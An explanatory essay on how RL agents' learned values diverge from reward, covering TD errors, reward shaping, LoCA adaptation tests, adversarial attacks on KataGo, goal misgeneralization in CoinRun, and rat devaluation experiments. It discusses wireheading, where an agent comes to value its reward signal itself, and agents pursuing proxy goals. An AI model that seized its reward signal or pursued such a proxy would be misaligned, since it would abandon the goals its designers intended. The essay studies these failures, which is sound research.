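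Besides accuracy on average, Demski wanted the value function's predictions to have at most a very low probability of being catastrophically bad. Suppose an agent has 10,000 possible plans, each with a true value between 0 and 100, and its value function is exactly right about all but one, which it overrates by 1,000. The average error is only 0.1, but a planner that compares all 10,000 will pick the overrated plan. As a test, Demski suggested that the learned function should be closer to the true one than any altered version with catastrophic results would be. He admitted that this formulation was rough, and it doesn't specify how to measure closeness.

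Byrnes thought that safety might not require a close match. If an agent does nothing whenever its best plan has a negative value, it may be enough for the value function to give every catastrophic plan a negative value, even if it is badly wrong about everything else. The agent must also not be motivated to change itself in a way that undoes this. Ordinary TD training doesn't guarantee the conditions that either proposal requires, because it reduces errors mainly in the states the agent visits most.

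### Why the estimates go wrong

After its third trip through the three rooms, the agent values A at 0.10. If it can then choose between the walk and an immediate reward of 0.3, it takes the 0.3, even though the walk is really worth 0.81. If it always picks the option with the higher estimate, it will never take the walk again and never discover its mistake. Overestimates are easier to correct, unless the first try is fatal, because the agent acts on them and then receives less than it predicted.

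Q-learning, a TD method that learns a value for each action in each state, has been proven to find the best behaviour if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This is impossible in a large world.

Q-learning also produces overestimates, because its update uses the highest value among the next actions and so tends to pick out values that are too high, as a planner does when it compares many plans. Sutton and Barto give an agent a choice between stopping with no reward and moving to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary a lot. Moving there is always a mistake, yet Q-learning strongly favours it at first because a few of those actions happen to have given high rewards. The remedy is to learn two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value, which seems to remove the harm in this example.

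An agent may also be unable to represent the true values. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent jumps at random along a line of 1,000 positions, up to 100 at a time. It gets −1 for falling off the left end and 1 for falling off the right. The true values rise in nearly a straight line from left to right, but the agent can store only ten numbers, one for each block of 100 positions. Its value function is therefore a staircase, and more experience won't smooth it. Positions 1 and 100, for example, must share a number. The agent visits position 100 more than three times as often as position 1, so the shared number ends up closer to position 100's true value.

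A neural network has many parameters, but it still has to share them among states, which can cause errors in its value estimates. TD learning can add to this error because it updates estimates using other estimates. When the estimator is a weighted sum of features, the average squared error that TD learning settles at can be as much as 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error those features allow, or 100 times when γ is 0.99. The estimates can also grow without limit if the agent updates states in different proportions from those in which its policy visits them.

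Another problem is which part of a situation should get credit for a reward. Byrnes suggests in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that the learning rule is crude and has no understanding of the world. When a reward differs from the prediction, the rule may change the value of whatever the agent is thinking about or was just thinking about. Someone humming a tune when good news arrives might come to like the tune a little more. Later experience can undo this, but only if she hums the tune on days without good news. Byrnes expects the resulting desires to be somewhat incoherent.

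Correct value estimates can become stale when the reward changes. Suppose the agent in the three rooms has learned the true values, and its designer then changes the reward for leaving C from 1 to −1. The designer puts the agent directly in C, and it leaves. The TD error is −2, so C's value drops from 1 to 0. The values of A and B are still 0.81 and 0.9, because the agent hasn't returned to those rooms.

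Suppose instead that the agent's reward model now correctly predicts −1 for leaving C. From A, a planner that looks one step ahead still scores the walk at 0.81. Looking two steps ahead gives a score of 0, and looking three steps ahead gives the correct score, −0.81. An agent with no model would have to walk through the rooms again, perhaps many times, to correct its estimates.

In this example, the agent's predictions contradict each other. Its value function gives C a value of 0, but its reward model predicts −1 for leaving C, which ends the trip. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, point out that a model and a value function learned separately may agree only after unlimited training. They tried training the two to match real experience and also to agree with each other on imagined experience.

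The results depended on which predictions were adjusted. In small random environments, moving each value towards the predicted reward plus the next value made the value estimates accurate sooner. Changing the predicted rewards and next values to fit the present value made the estimates worse. A third version, which adjusted all three predictions at once, also did poorly when Farquhar and colleagues applied it to larger agents. They suspect that it drifted towards useless solutions, such as predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere, which satisfies the Bellman equation even when the actual rewards are not zero. An agent can therefore make its predictions consistent by thinking, but it needs actual rewards to find out which predictions were right.

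### Candy and the reward signal

The way an agent assigns credit affects whether it comes to value the reward signal itself. Byrnes argues that the order of learning matters, a principle he calls "finders keepers". We learn early in life that eating candy leads to reward. Later, we learn that certain neural signals go with the same reward. This doesn't by itself make us want the signals, because candy already predicts the reward and there is no prediction error left to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking and have observed it in animals.

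To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore delays and treat a situation's value as the sum of the weights of the features present. After each reward, the weight of every feature present changes by a quarter of the prediction error. This is essentially the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which Sutton and Barto treat as a simpler model related to TD learning.

Suppose "candy" already has a weight of 1 when the agent starts to notice a second feature, "reward signal", with a weight of 0. The agent eats candy and receives a reward of 1. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so neither weight changes, however often this happens.

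Suppose another agent notices both features from the start, with both weights at 0. The first reward produces an error of 1, and each weight rises to 0.25. The next error is 0.5, and each weight rises to 0.375. Both weights level off at 0.5. Both agents predict the reward for eating candy perfectly, but they assign different values to plans that involve only one of the two features.

| Plan | Candy learned first | Both learned together |
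|---|---|---|
| Candy, with the signal | 1 | 1 |
| Candy, without the signal | 1 | 0.5 |
| The signal, without candy | 0 | 0.5 |
| The signal, without candy, after one actual try | 0.25 | 0.625 |

If fetching the candy takes effort worth 0.6 and producing the signal directly takes none, the agent that learned about candy first scores candy at 0.4 and the bare signal at 0, so it goes for the candy. The other agent scores candy at 0.4 and the bare signal at 0.5, so it goes for the signal. The same reward function trained both agents, and their predictions were equally accurate for everything they had experienced.

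The last row shows what happens if each agent gets the signal without candy once and receives the usual reward of 1. For the first agent, the error is 1, and the signal's weight rises from 0 to 0.25. Because this agent had given the signal no value, it would get the signal alone only by accident or through exploration. But if it keeps experiencing both the signal alone and candy with the signal, the only weights that predict every reward correctly are 1 for the signal and 0 for candy, so blocking preserves candy's value only until the agent has evidence that separates the two.

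Blocking also depends on how well candy predicts reward. If only half of all candy is good, candy's weight will hover around 0.5, and each good piece will produce a prediction error. The reward signal is present only when the candy is good, so it predicts the reward better than candy does, and credit gradually shifts to it. Byrnes's argument assumes an accurate earlier predictor, but many of the things we want predict reward less reliably.

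Timing may help candy keep its learned value. The full TD model predicts that a new cue can escape blocking if it comes before the old one, and that the old cue then loses value. Sutton and Barto report that a later experiment with rabbits confirmed this. Byrnes notes that if credit goes mainly to whatever slightly precedes the error, the reward signal itself is poorly timed to receive it. Whether an agent would seize the reward signal (wireheading) depends on more than these weights.

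### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reward function

We can't work out an agent's exact reward function just by watching what it does, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and if every action always earns the same reward, all policies are equally good.

A less obvious case comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards its task. A careless bonus can distract the agent from the task altogether. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never changes which policy is best. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds this to the reward for each step:

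F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up these bonuses over a plan, with discounting, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out, and over an endless future only −Φ(start) remains. Every plan from the same starting state therefore changes in value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Unless we know more about the environment, we can't guarantee that any other change to the reward function will preserve the best policy, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) extended this result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. They also discuss earlier findings that observing behaviour in several tasks removes some of the ambiguity about the reward function.

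The can-collecting robot shows how different two equivalent reward functions can look. If a high battery has a potential of 10 and a low battery has a potential of 0, recharging earns 9 instead of 0, and searching on a high battery loses 3.5 on average instead of earning 2. On a low battery, recharging, waiting and searching are still worth 12.4, 12.2 and 11.3. On a high battery, every action is worth exactly 10 less than before, so searching is still best. Yet someone who read the new reward function might think the designer wanted a robot that likes recharging and dislikes searching.

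The designer could get the same effect by changing the agent's initial value estimates instead of its rewards. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Given the same experience, the two agents make the same updates throughout learning.

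For instance, one robot starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives the shaped rewards. When it first recharges, its TD error is 9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 9. Another robot receives the original rewards but starts with estimates of 10 for every action on a high battery. When it first recharges, its TD error is also 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Sutton and Barto recommend an initial guess like this over extra rewards for subgoals, because those rewards may produce behaviour the designer didn't intend.

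*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the equivalence assumes that the learners being compared receive the same sequence of samples. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in practice, the benefit of a shaping bonus depends heavily on the agent's initial estimates. If the potential is the true value under the best policy, the best action in each state is worth 0 after shaping, and every other action is worth less than 0. An agent whose estimates all start at 0 therefore can't tell a best action it has tried from an action it hasn't.

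Still, the proof describes two robots that have different reward functions and different value functions but make the same choices with the same probabilities. If wanting is whatever makes an agent choose one plan over another, they want the same things. Both robots have the same gaps between the values of their options, and an observer cannot infer either the rewards or the absolute values from their choices.

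This holds only for agents that choose by comparing options, a condition set out in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020). In Byrnes's account of the brain, the sign of valence also matters, because a thought with negative valence goes away. Suppose the can robot switched itself off whenever its best option had a negative value. If a high battery has a potential of 10, the robot's best option in that state is worth 3.8. Raising the potential to 20 would lower this to −6.2, and the robot would switch itself off.

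The equivalence can also fail for an agent that ignores rewards beyond its planning horizon. Suppose a robot with a low battery plans one step ahead and has no value function. It waits for cans under the original rewards but drives to the charger under the shaped rewards, which are an immediate 9 for recharging, 4 for searching and 1 for waiting. The shaping bonus accounts for later rewards, as a value function otherwise would.

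## What do artificial agents do when reward and learned value disagree?

Experimenters can tell whether an agent follows its learned values or the reward only when the two favour different actions. The simplest way to create such a case is to train the agent and then change a reward. Neuroscientists do this with animals and people, and *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a test for artificial agents. In the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, the reward changes in one small region, the agent then sees only that region, and the experimenters check whether it changes its behaviour everywhere else.

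### The LoCA test

The agent moves around a space with two goals, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives 2, and nothing else gives any. Once the agent has learned this, the experimenters cut the reward at T1 to 1. For a while they start every episode inside a zone around T1 that the agent can't leave, so it keeps getting the smaller reward and has no new experience of the rest of the space. Then they start it between the two goals and watch where it goes.

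One test space was a grid 25 cells long, with γ at 0.97. For an agent twelve steps from each goal, going to T1 is worth about 2.9 before the change and going to T2 about 1.4. After the change, going to T1 is worth only 0.7, so the agent should go to T2. An agent with a correct model has the information to work this out, but its stored value for the cell it is in stays at 2.9 until something updates it.

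Van Seijen and colleagues scored each agent by its regret, which grows with the extra training it needs before it reliably heads for T2. An agent that learned a model and recomputed all its values from that model scored 0, even when the experimenters slowed its learning or added irrelevant information to its states. An agent that learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state scored 1.72. Sarsa, a standard model-free method, scored 14.92.

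They also tested MuZero, on a task in which an underpowered cart has to get up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was standing almost still at the bottom. With its best settings, MuZero scored 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa, so it clearly gained something from its model. But it still needed fresh experience before it stopped heading for the hilltop. Doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference.

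In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test by dropping the regret score. They instead asked whether an agent that trains only near T1 comes close to the best possible return from starting points across the space. They tried three model-based agents on the grid, with a quarter of all moves replaced by random ones. All three learned the original task about equally well, but the only one that switched to T2 was the agent that kept updating the values of randomly chosen states, including states it had not visited recently.

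The agent that updated only its current state did worse than Sarsa. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while this agent mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, probably because its values were up to date only inside the zone. If the agent is four steps from T1 and its next step would take it into the zone, it scores that step at about 0.9, ignoring random moves. It scores a step back at about 3.4, because the values outside the zone date from when T1 gave a reward of 4. Once it has stepped back, those same values lead it towards T1 again.

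This agent's reward model was right about T1, but its value function was wrong about the cells around it, and the agent followed the value function to a place with no reward. Looking a few more steps ahead would not have helped, because a plan that ends just outside the zone still relies on the stale value of its last cell. However, the experimenters froze learning while they measured this. If the agent had kept learning, it would have corrected the values of the cells it was pacing through.

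The third agent failed for a different reason. Its model predicted the state and the total reward two steps ahead, given only the first action. Its predictions therefore reflected the agent's old choice of second action, and outside the zone they were still based on the agent heading for T1. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same problem, with a regret of 1.68 for a one-step model, 24.87 for a two-step model and 34.77 for a five-step model. A reward model of this kind is partway to being a value function, because its predictions depend on a policy and become outdated in the same way.

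### Stale values or a faulty reward model?

Failing the LoCA test doesn't by itself show that an agent's value function caused the failure, but Wan and colleagues think MuZero's value function was partly responsible. MuZero uses search to compute a value target when it visits a state, stores that target, and later trains its value function on it. While the agent is confined to the zone around T1, the stored targets for states outside the zone don't change, so neither do its values for those states. Wan and colleagues inferred this from how MuZero works and didn't test it by altering the program. MuZero's designers described a procedure called reanalyse, which reruns the search on old experience with the latest network. If the explanation is right, reanalyse should allow the smaller reward to affect values outside the zone.

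PlaNet has no value function and ranks plans only by their predicted rewards, so stale values can't explain its failures. It had been unable to learn the hill task, probably because reaching a goal there takes 80 to 120 steps. Wan and colleagues gave it an easier task, in which a simulated arm with two joints earns reward for every moment its tip is on a target, and lengthened its planning horizon to 50 steps. Both PlaNet and DreamerV2, which has a critic, learned this task but failed to adapt when the reward at T1 fell.

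The cause was in the reward models. Both agents learn from a large store of past experience. When the experimenters left the store alone, it still held many examples of T1 paying 4, and the agents went on overrating T1. When they emptied the store at the moment of the change, the agents learned the correct reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. (Neural networks tend to lose what they have stopped practising, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.)

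A year later, much of the same group found a remedy that changes only which stored experiences the agents delete (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*). When a new experience arrives and the agent already has enough from nearby states, it deletes the oldest of those and keeps its experiences from elsewhere. With this change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 switched to T2 and came close to the best possible return.

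DreamerV2's reward predictions show what went wrong. With the ordinary large replay buffer, it predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1, roughly what it would learn if half its examples from there were out of date. This was still more than T2's reward of 2, so going to T1 was the right choice according to its own predictions. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted T1's new reward of 1 but no longer predicted T2's reward correctly. With local forgetting, it predicted both well. Its critic learns from predicted rewards in imagined sequences, so once the predictions were right, the critic could correct its values without the agent revisiting the rest of the space.

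The 2022 failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 are therefore best read as fixable failures of the reward model. It is less clear how widely the fix applies. The arm reaches a target in about 25 actions, and exploring is easy. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect longer tasks to make planning harder as well, and they didn't test MuZero. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of LoCA in which the rewards are partly random or the effects of actions also change.

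*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) also studies changes in what actions do, using the newer DreamerV3. The agent monitors its prediction errors and discards old experience when they suggest that the environment has changed. This is close to the local forgetting remedy, but the dynamics change, not the reward, so it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a goal that was no longer rewarding.

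*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) removes the ground-truth reward. After pre-training, a DreamerV3 agent keeps updating its predictions of how the world moves, while its reward predictor stays frozen. The frozen predictor guides the agent as it adapts to changes, such as a body that no longer moves as it did. This is useful on another planet, where engineers can't measure reward, but the robot would have no way to learn through this procedure that the mission's reward had changed after launch.

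### A Go program that is sure it is winning

In the LoCA tests, the experimenters changed the reward function. In games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program built much like AlphaZero, the reward function stays the same and the program plans with the exact rules. KataGo doesn't rely on a learned model of the world or of reward, so any mistake must come from its learned value and policy networks, or from a search too short to correct them.

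Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and had access to the network's output for any position, but not to its weights. Training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program loses to human amateurs, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at a level well above the best humans.

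The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. In some games, the estimate swings wildly for a while before it collapses.

One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

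KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new version beat the old attacker almost every time, until Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own, and found that new attackers beat all of them. For one of their own defences, they trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type focused too much on small areas of the board.

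| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 (no search) | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
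| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
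| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Each defended version faced an attacker trained to beat it or a closely related version, and some of those attackers had more training than others, so the rows don't form a ranking. The win rates at 1 million and 10 million positions come from only 50 games each, and the 17.5% comes from 40.

More search helped, but searching about 2,400 times as many positions, 10 million instead of 4,096, only raised the original KataGo's share of wins from 2.7% to 28%. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Search helped much more against the fresh attacker in the nine-round experiment. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. The last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

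Averaging over more positions doesn't help much here because KataGo seems to misjudge the ring itself, so it will repeat the mistake in most of the continuations it examines until the search reaches the capture. Training on examples has a similar weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that the nine attackers built rings that differed in size, location and the stones inside. To a human, these variations are subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one didn't carry over smoothly to the next.

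These games are evidence about the worst case, because an opponent had to search for positions that KataGo misjudges. In ordinary play, KataGo remains far better than any human. The win rates also don't separate the value network from the policy network. Without search, KataGo plays straight from its policy, so the 100% in the first row reflects only the policy. An earlier attack also worked mainly on the policy, by getting KataGo without search to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The value network's own output shows that it is wrong about the rings, since it was 99% confident of winning games that KataGo went on to lose.

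KataGo's training rewarded it for winning, but against this attacker it repeatedly picks losing moves because its learned value function assigns high values to the resulting positions.

### Can search correct a wrong value?

KataGo searches with the true rules, but an agent that learns its model has to correct its values with predictions that may also be wrong. He et al. found that MuZero's model predicts unfamiliar action sequences poorly, and also examined whether this limits what planning can achieve. They saved copies of each agent throughout training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the agent's behaviour at another.

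Each model was most accurate about the agent's behaviour at the same stage of training. In the pole-balancing and spacecraft tasks, early models were badly wrong about the better behaviour that the same agent learned later. As He and colleagues point out, searching more deeply with a model won't find a good policy if the model doesn't predict good results for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because its predictions covered only five steps, compared with ten in the other two tasks.

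They then ran the same search in MuZero's learned model and in the true environment, using random play instead of the value network to evaluate the leaves. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, searching the learned model with guidance from the policy network gave somewhat better play than the policy network alone, given enough simulations, but the gain was much smaller than the gain from searching the true environment. In Breakout, searching the learned model never beat the policy network.

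The experiment provides evidence about whether search could correct errors in MuZero's values. It did not measure how accurate those values are, because it removed the value network. When the value function overrates an unusual plan, search can expose the mistake only if the model correctly predicts what the plan leads to, and the model predicts unusual plans worst. The policy network also steers the search away from most unusual plans, so any wrong values they have go uncorrected.

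There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. MuZero trains its model to predict rewards along the action sequences the agent actually took, without checking the predicted states in between. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) shows with a small example that this kind of training can give a false model a lower loss than the true one. An agent's first action takes it to room A or room C with equal chance. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In C, the rewards are reversed.

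Suppose the agent has been acting at random. The true model samples room A or C at random, so half the time it samples the wrong room and its reward prediction is off by 1. Its average squared error is 0.5. A false model has a single room B in which both actions give a reward of 0.5. Its prediction is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25, and training favours it over the true model. An agent that checks which room it is in can get a reward of 1 every time, but every policy is worth 0.5 in the false model, so searching in that model can't reveal the better policy.

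The example depends on randomness in the environment. In a deterministic environment, such as the three that He and colleagues used, training does select the true model given unlimited data, but Jiang shows that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Jiang simplifies the training method to make the proofs possible, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

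### The coin at the end of the level

Reward and learned behaviour can also diverge when nobody changes the reward and no opponent interferes. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues an aim that matched the reward only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the standard demonstrations. One uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they tended to run to the end of the level without touching the coin.

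A second experiment put a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse still tended to go to the corner. In both games, the reward function stayed the same after training. Training had not required the agents to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, or the cheese from the corner. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of candy and the reward signal.

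These agents are model-free, and their critic serves only to train the actor. When an agent runs past the coin, we see what its actor does, but not whether its critic assigns high value to the coin, the far wall, or both. To find out, researchers would have to examine the critic's estimates on levels where the coin has moved. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reward does not fully determine an agent's aims, but much weaker evidence that the value function determines the rest.

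An agent that plans would not necessarily do better. If its reward model had learned from the same levels, it too could predict reward for reaching the far end, and the planner would find an efficient route past the coin. Its advantage over the actor in CoinRun would be that it could begin to correct its reward model after a single unrewarded trip to the end of a level. If it also managed its memories as in the LoCA remedy, the correction could change plans it had not retried.

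## What do animals and people do when a reward changes?

Psychologists were changing rewards to find out what guides an animal's choices long before anyone tried it on artificial agents. Their standard method is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Later, away from the lever, the experimenters make the rat dislike the food, usually by making it ill after it eats. Then they return the rat to the lever, disconnect the food supply and count its presses. Without food, the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something it dislikes. If it presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad.

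Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a well-known version in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. Some rats then became ill after eating the pellets they had earned, and others after eating the free ones. In the test without food, the rats that had developed an aversion to the earned pellets pressed the lever less than the others. A stored value for pressing the lever couldn't have produced this difference, because neither group had pressed it between falling ill and the test. The stored value would have stayed high, as the values of rooms A and B did when the reward for leaving room C changed.

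Heavy training can remove the effect. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) cites a 1982 experiment by Adams as an early demonstration that heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for a food that has lost its worth. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on the current worth of its outcome, and a habit if it doesn't.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain contains both a planner and a store of values learned by TD, and that whichever has the less uncertain estimates controls behavior. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why control should shift from the planner to the stored values as a task becomes familiar. A planner makes good use of a little experience, but its long calculations add noise. Stored values are poor at first, because TD learning bases its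 estimates on other estimates, but they improve with experience and take no effort to look up.

Dayan and Berridge offer another explanation for the persistent pressing. With long training, the rat's prediction may change from "this particular pellet" to "something tasty", and an illness linked to the pellet's exact flavour wouldn't make that vaguer prediction less appealing. The rat would still be planning, but with a less detailed model. Byrnes rejects the division between habits and planning. In his account, the idea of biting one's nails and the idea of going out for candy are both thoughts in the same world model. After enough repetition, the thought of the action has positive valence by itself, without any thought of the outcome. Persistent pressing therefore doesn't prove that a separate store of values now controls the behaviour.

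### Tasting the food again

A rat that plans still needs an estimate of what the food is worth. In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once, right after the rats drank a sugar solution they had been pressing a lever for. Some of these rats then drank the solution again, with no lever present, and others got only water. The illness reduced pressing only in the rats that had tasted the solution again and so found out that it now disgusted them.

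Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth.

Changes in hunger and thirst work in much the same way. In an experiment that Dickinson and Balleine describe in a 2002 review, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with both devices disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had been given free sugar water and pellets before training. Those that had been thirsty then later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but those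 that had been hungry did not.

Psychologists call this incentive learning. The untaught rats presumably knew that the lever produced sugar water, but not that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat. That knowledge could have been missing from a reward model, which estimates what the drink is worth now, or from a value function, which estimates how good the plan of getting it is. We can't tell which from the number of lever presses. In either case, the rats planned with an outdated learned estimate of the drink's worth.

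Balleine's first study of the effect, from 1992, found an exception. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, unless they had already eaten the food in that state, but they seldom opened the flap to the food tray. Rats trained while well fed pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often. A change in hunger immediately affected flap opening, the last action before eating, but it affected lever pressing, a few seconds earlier, only after the rats had eaten the food in their new state.

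The effect also depends on what the animal has learned elsewhere. When another group used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats pressed for it without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine suspected that the weaker solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

### A cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case where rats responded to a changed reward without tasting it again. They squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the mouths of 12 rats. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall came out before squirts of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by no squirt. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar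 lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes staying pressed against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt loss, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever came out but no salt followed. The first time it appeared, the rats approached it and were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

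Later that day, the salt came with the lever again. The rats showed signs of enjoying it, such as sticking out their tongues, 40 times as often as on any previous day. But this good experience didn't make the lever more attractive. Several days later, when the rats' salt levels had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt since the day of the test.

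Robinson and Berridge argue that this contradicts theories in which a cue motivates an animal through its learned value, including TD learning. Every experience behind the lever's value had been bad, so a stored value would have kept the rats away. They describe the result with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Simplified, the lever's pull is

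pull = (r + log κ) + γ·V(next)

Here r is the learned worth of what the cue predicts, and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and leaves r unchanged. Suppose r is −2 and nothing else of value follows. If salt loss raises log κ to 5, the pull rises from −2 to 3 without any learning.

If κ were the same for every cue, the third lever would also have become attractive. The increase must apply only to salt, so the rat must remember what the salt lever predicts as well as how bad it was. Dayan and Berridge therefore call the process model-based, though it doesn't need a long chain of imagined actions. But if the rat's model contains only memories of strong salt tasting nasty, it is unclear where the new positive value comes from.

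### Byrnes's two layers

Byrnes argues that the rat didn't have to learn the value. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes two layers. In the first, various parts of the brain learn to predict whether a thought will lead to salivating, tensing up, eating a lot and so on. In the second, a fairly simple innate rule in the hypothalamus and brainstem combines these predictions into a score. Bodily state can change the rule at any moment, so the same prediction of a large meal adds to a plan's score when the animal is hungry and subtracts from it when the animal is full.

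For example, suppose the salt lever makes the learned layer predict salt with a strength of 0.9, and the innate rule multiplies this by −5 when the body has enough salt and by 5 when it lacks salt. When the body runs short of salt, the score immediately goes from −4.5 to 4.5, even though the learned layer's prediction hasn't changed. An agent whose learned layer had stored only the final score would still have −4.5 and couldn't tell that the number was about salt. Byrnes adds that an animal could learn the right response to each bodily state from rewards alone, but that this would take more trial and error. A lack of salt can kill, so natural selection would tend to favor animals born with the rule.

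He thinks the brain has hundreds of these bodily predictors and one much larger predictor of valence, which corresponds to the critic. He proposes that the bodily predictions fade quickly when there is a delay or distraction before the outcome, while valence predictions reach much further ahead. This would explain why thirsty rats had to learn about sugar water. The salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew, whereas the sugar water came only after the rat had pressed a lever, walked to the tray and opened a flap. The proposal also fits Balleine's finding that hunger affected opening the flap before it affected pressing the lever.

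If Byrnes is right, the brain partly supports both sides of the argument about what an agent wants. An innate rule helps score the outcomes an animal expects, so it influences choices directly as well as through learning. But the rule can score future outcomes only through the animal's learned predictions, so a rat that had never learned what the lever signaled would have ignored it.

### Objections to the two layers

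The rats may have learned more beforehand than the experimenters assumed. Byrnes points out that they had probably been slightly short of salt at times and that their feed probably tasted slightly salty. Their value function might have generalised from those occasions to a severe lack of salt and a very strong taste. He thinks this is less likely than his own account but worth testing. Robinson and Berridge note that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another metal lever attractive, although the third lever never became attractive to them.

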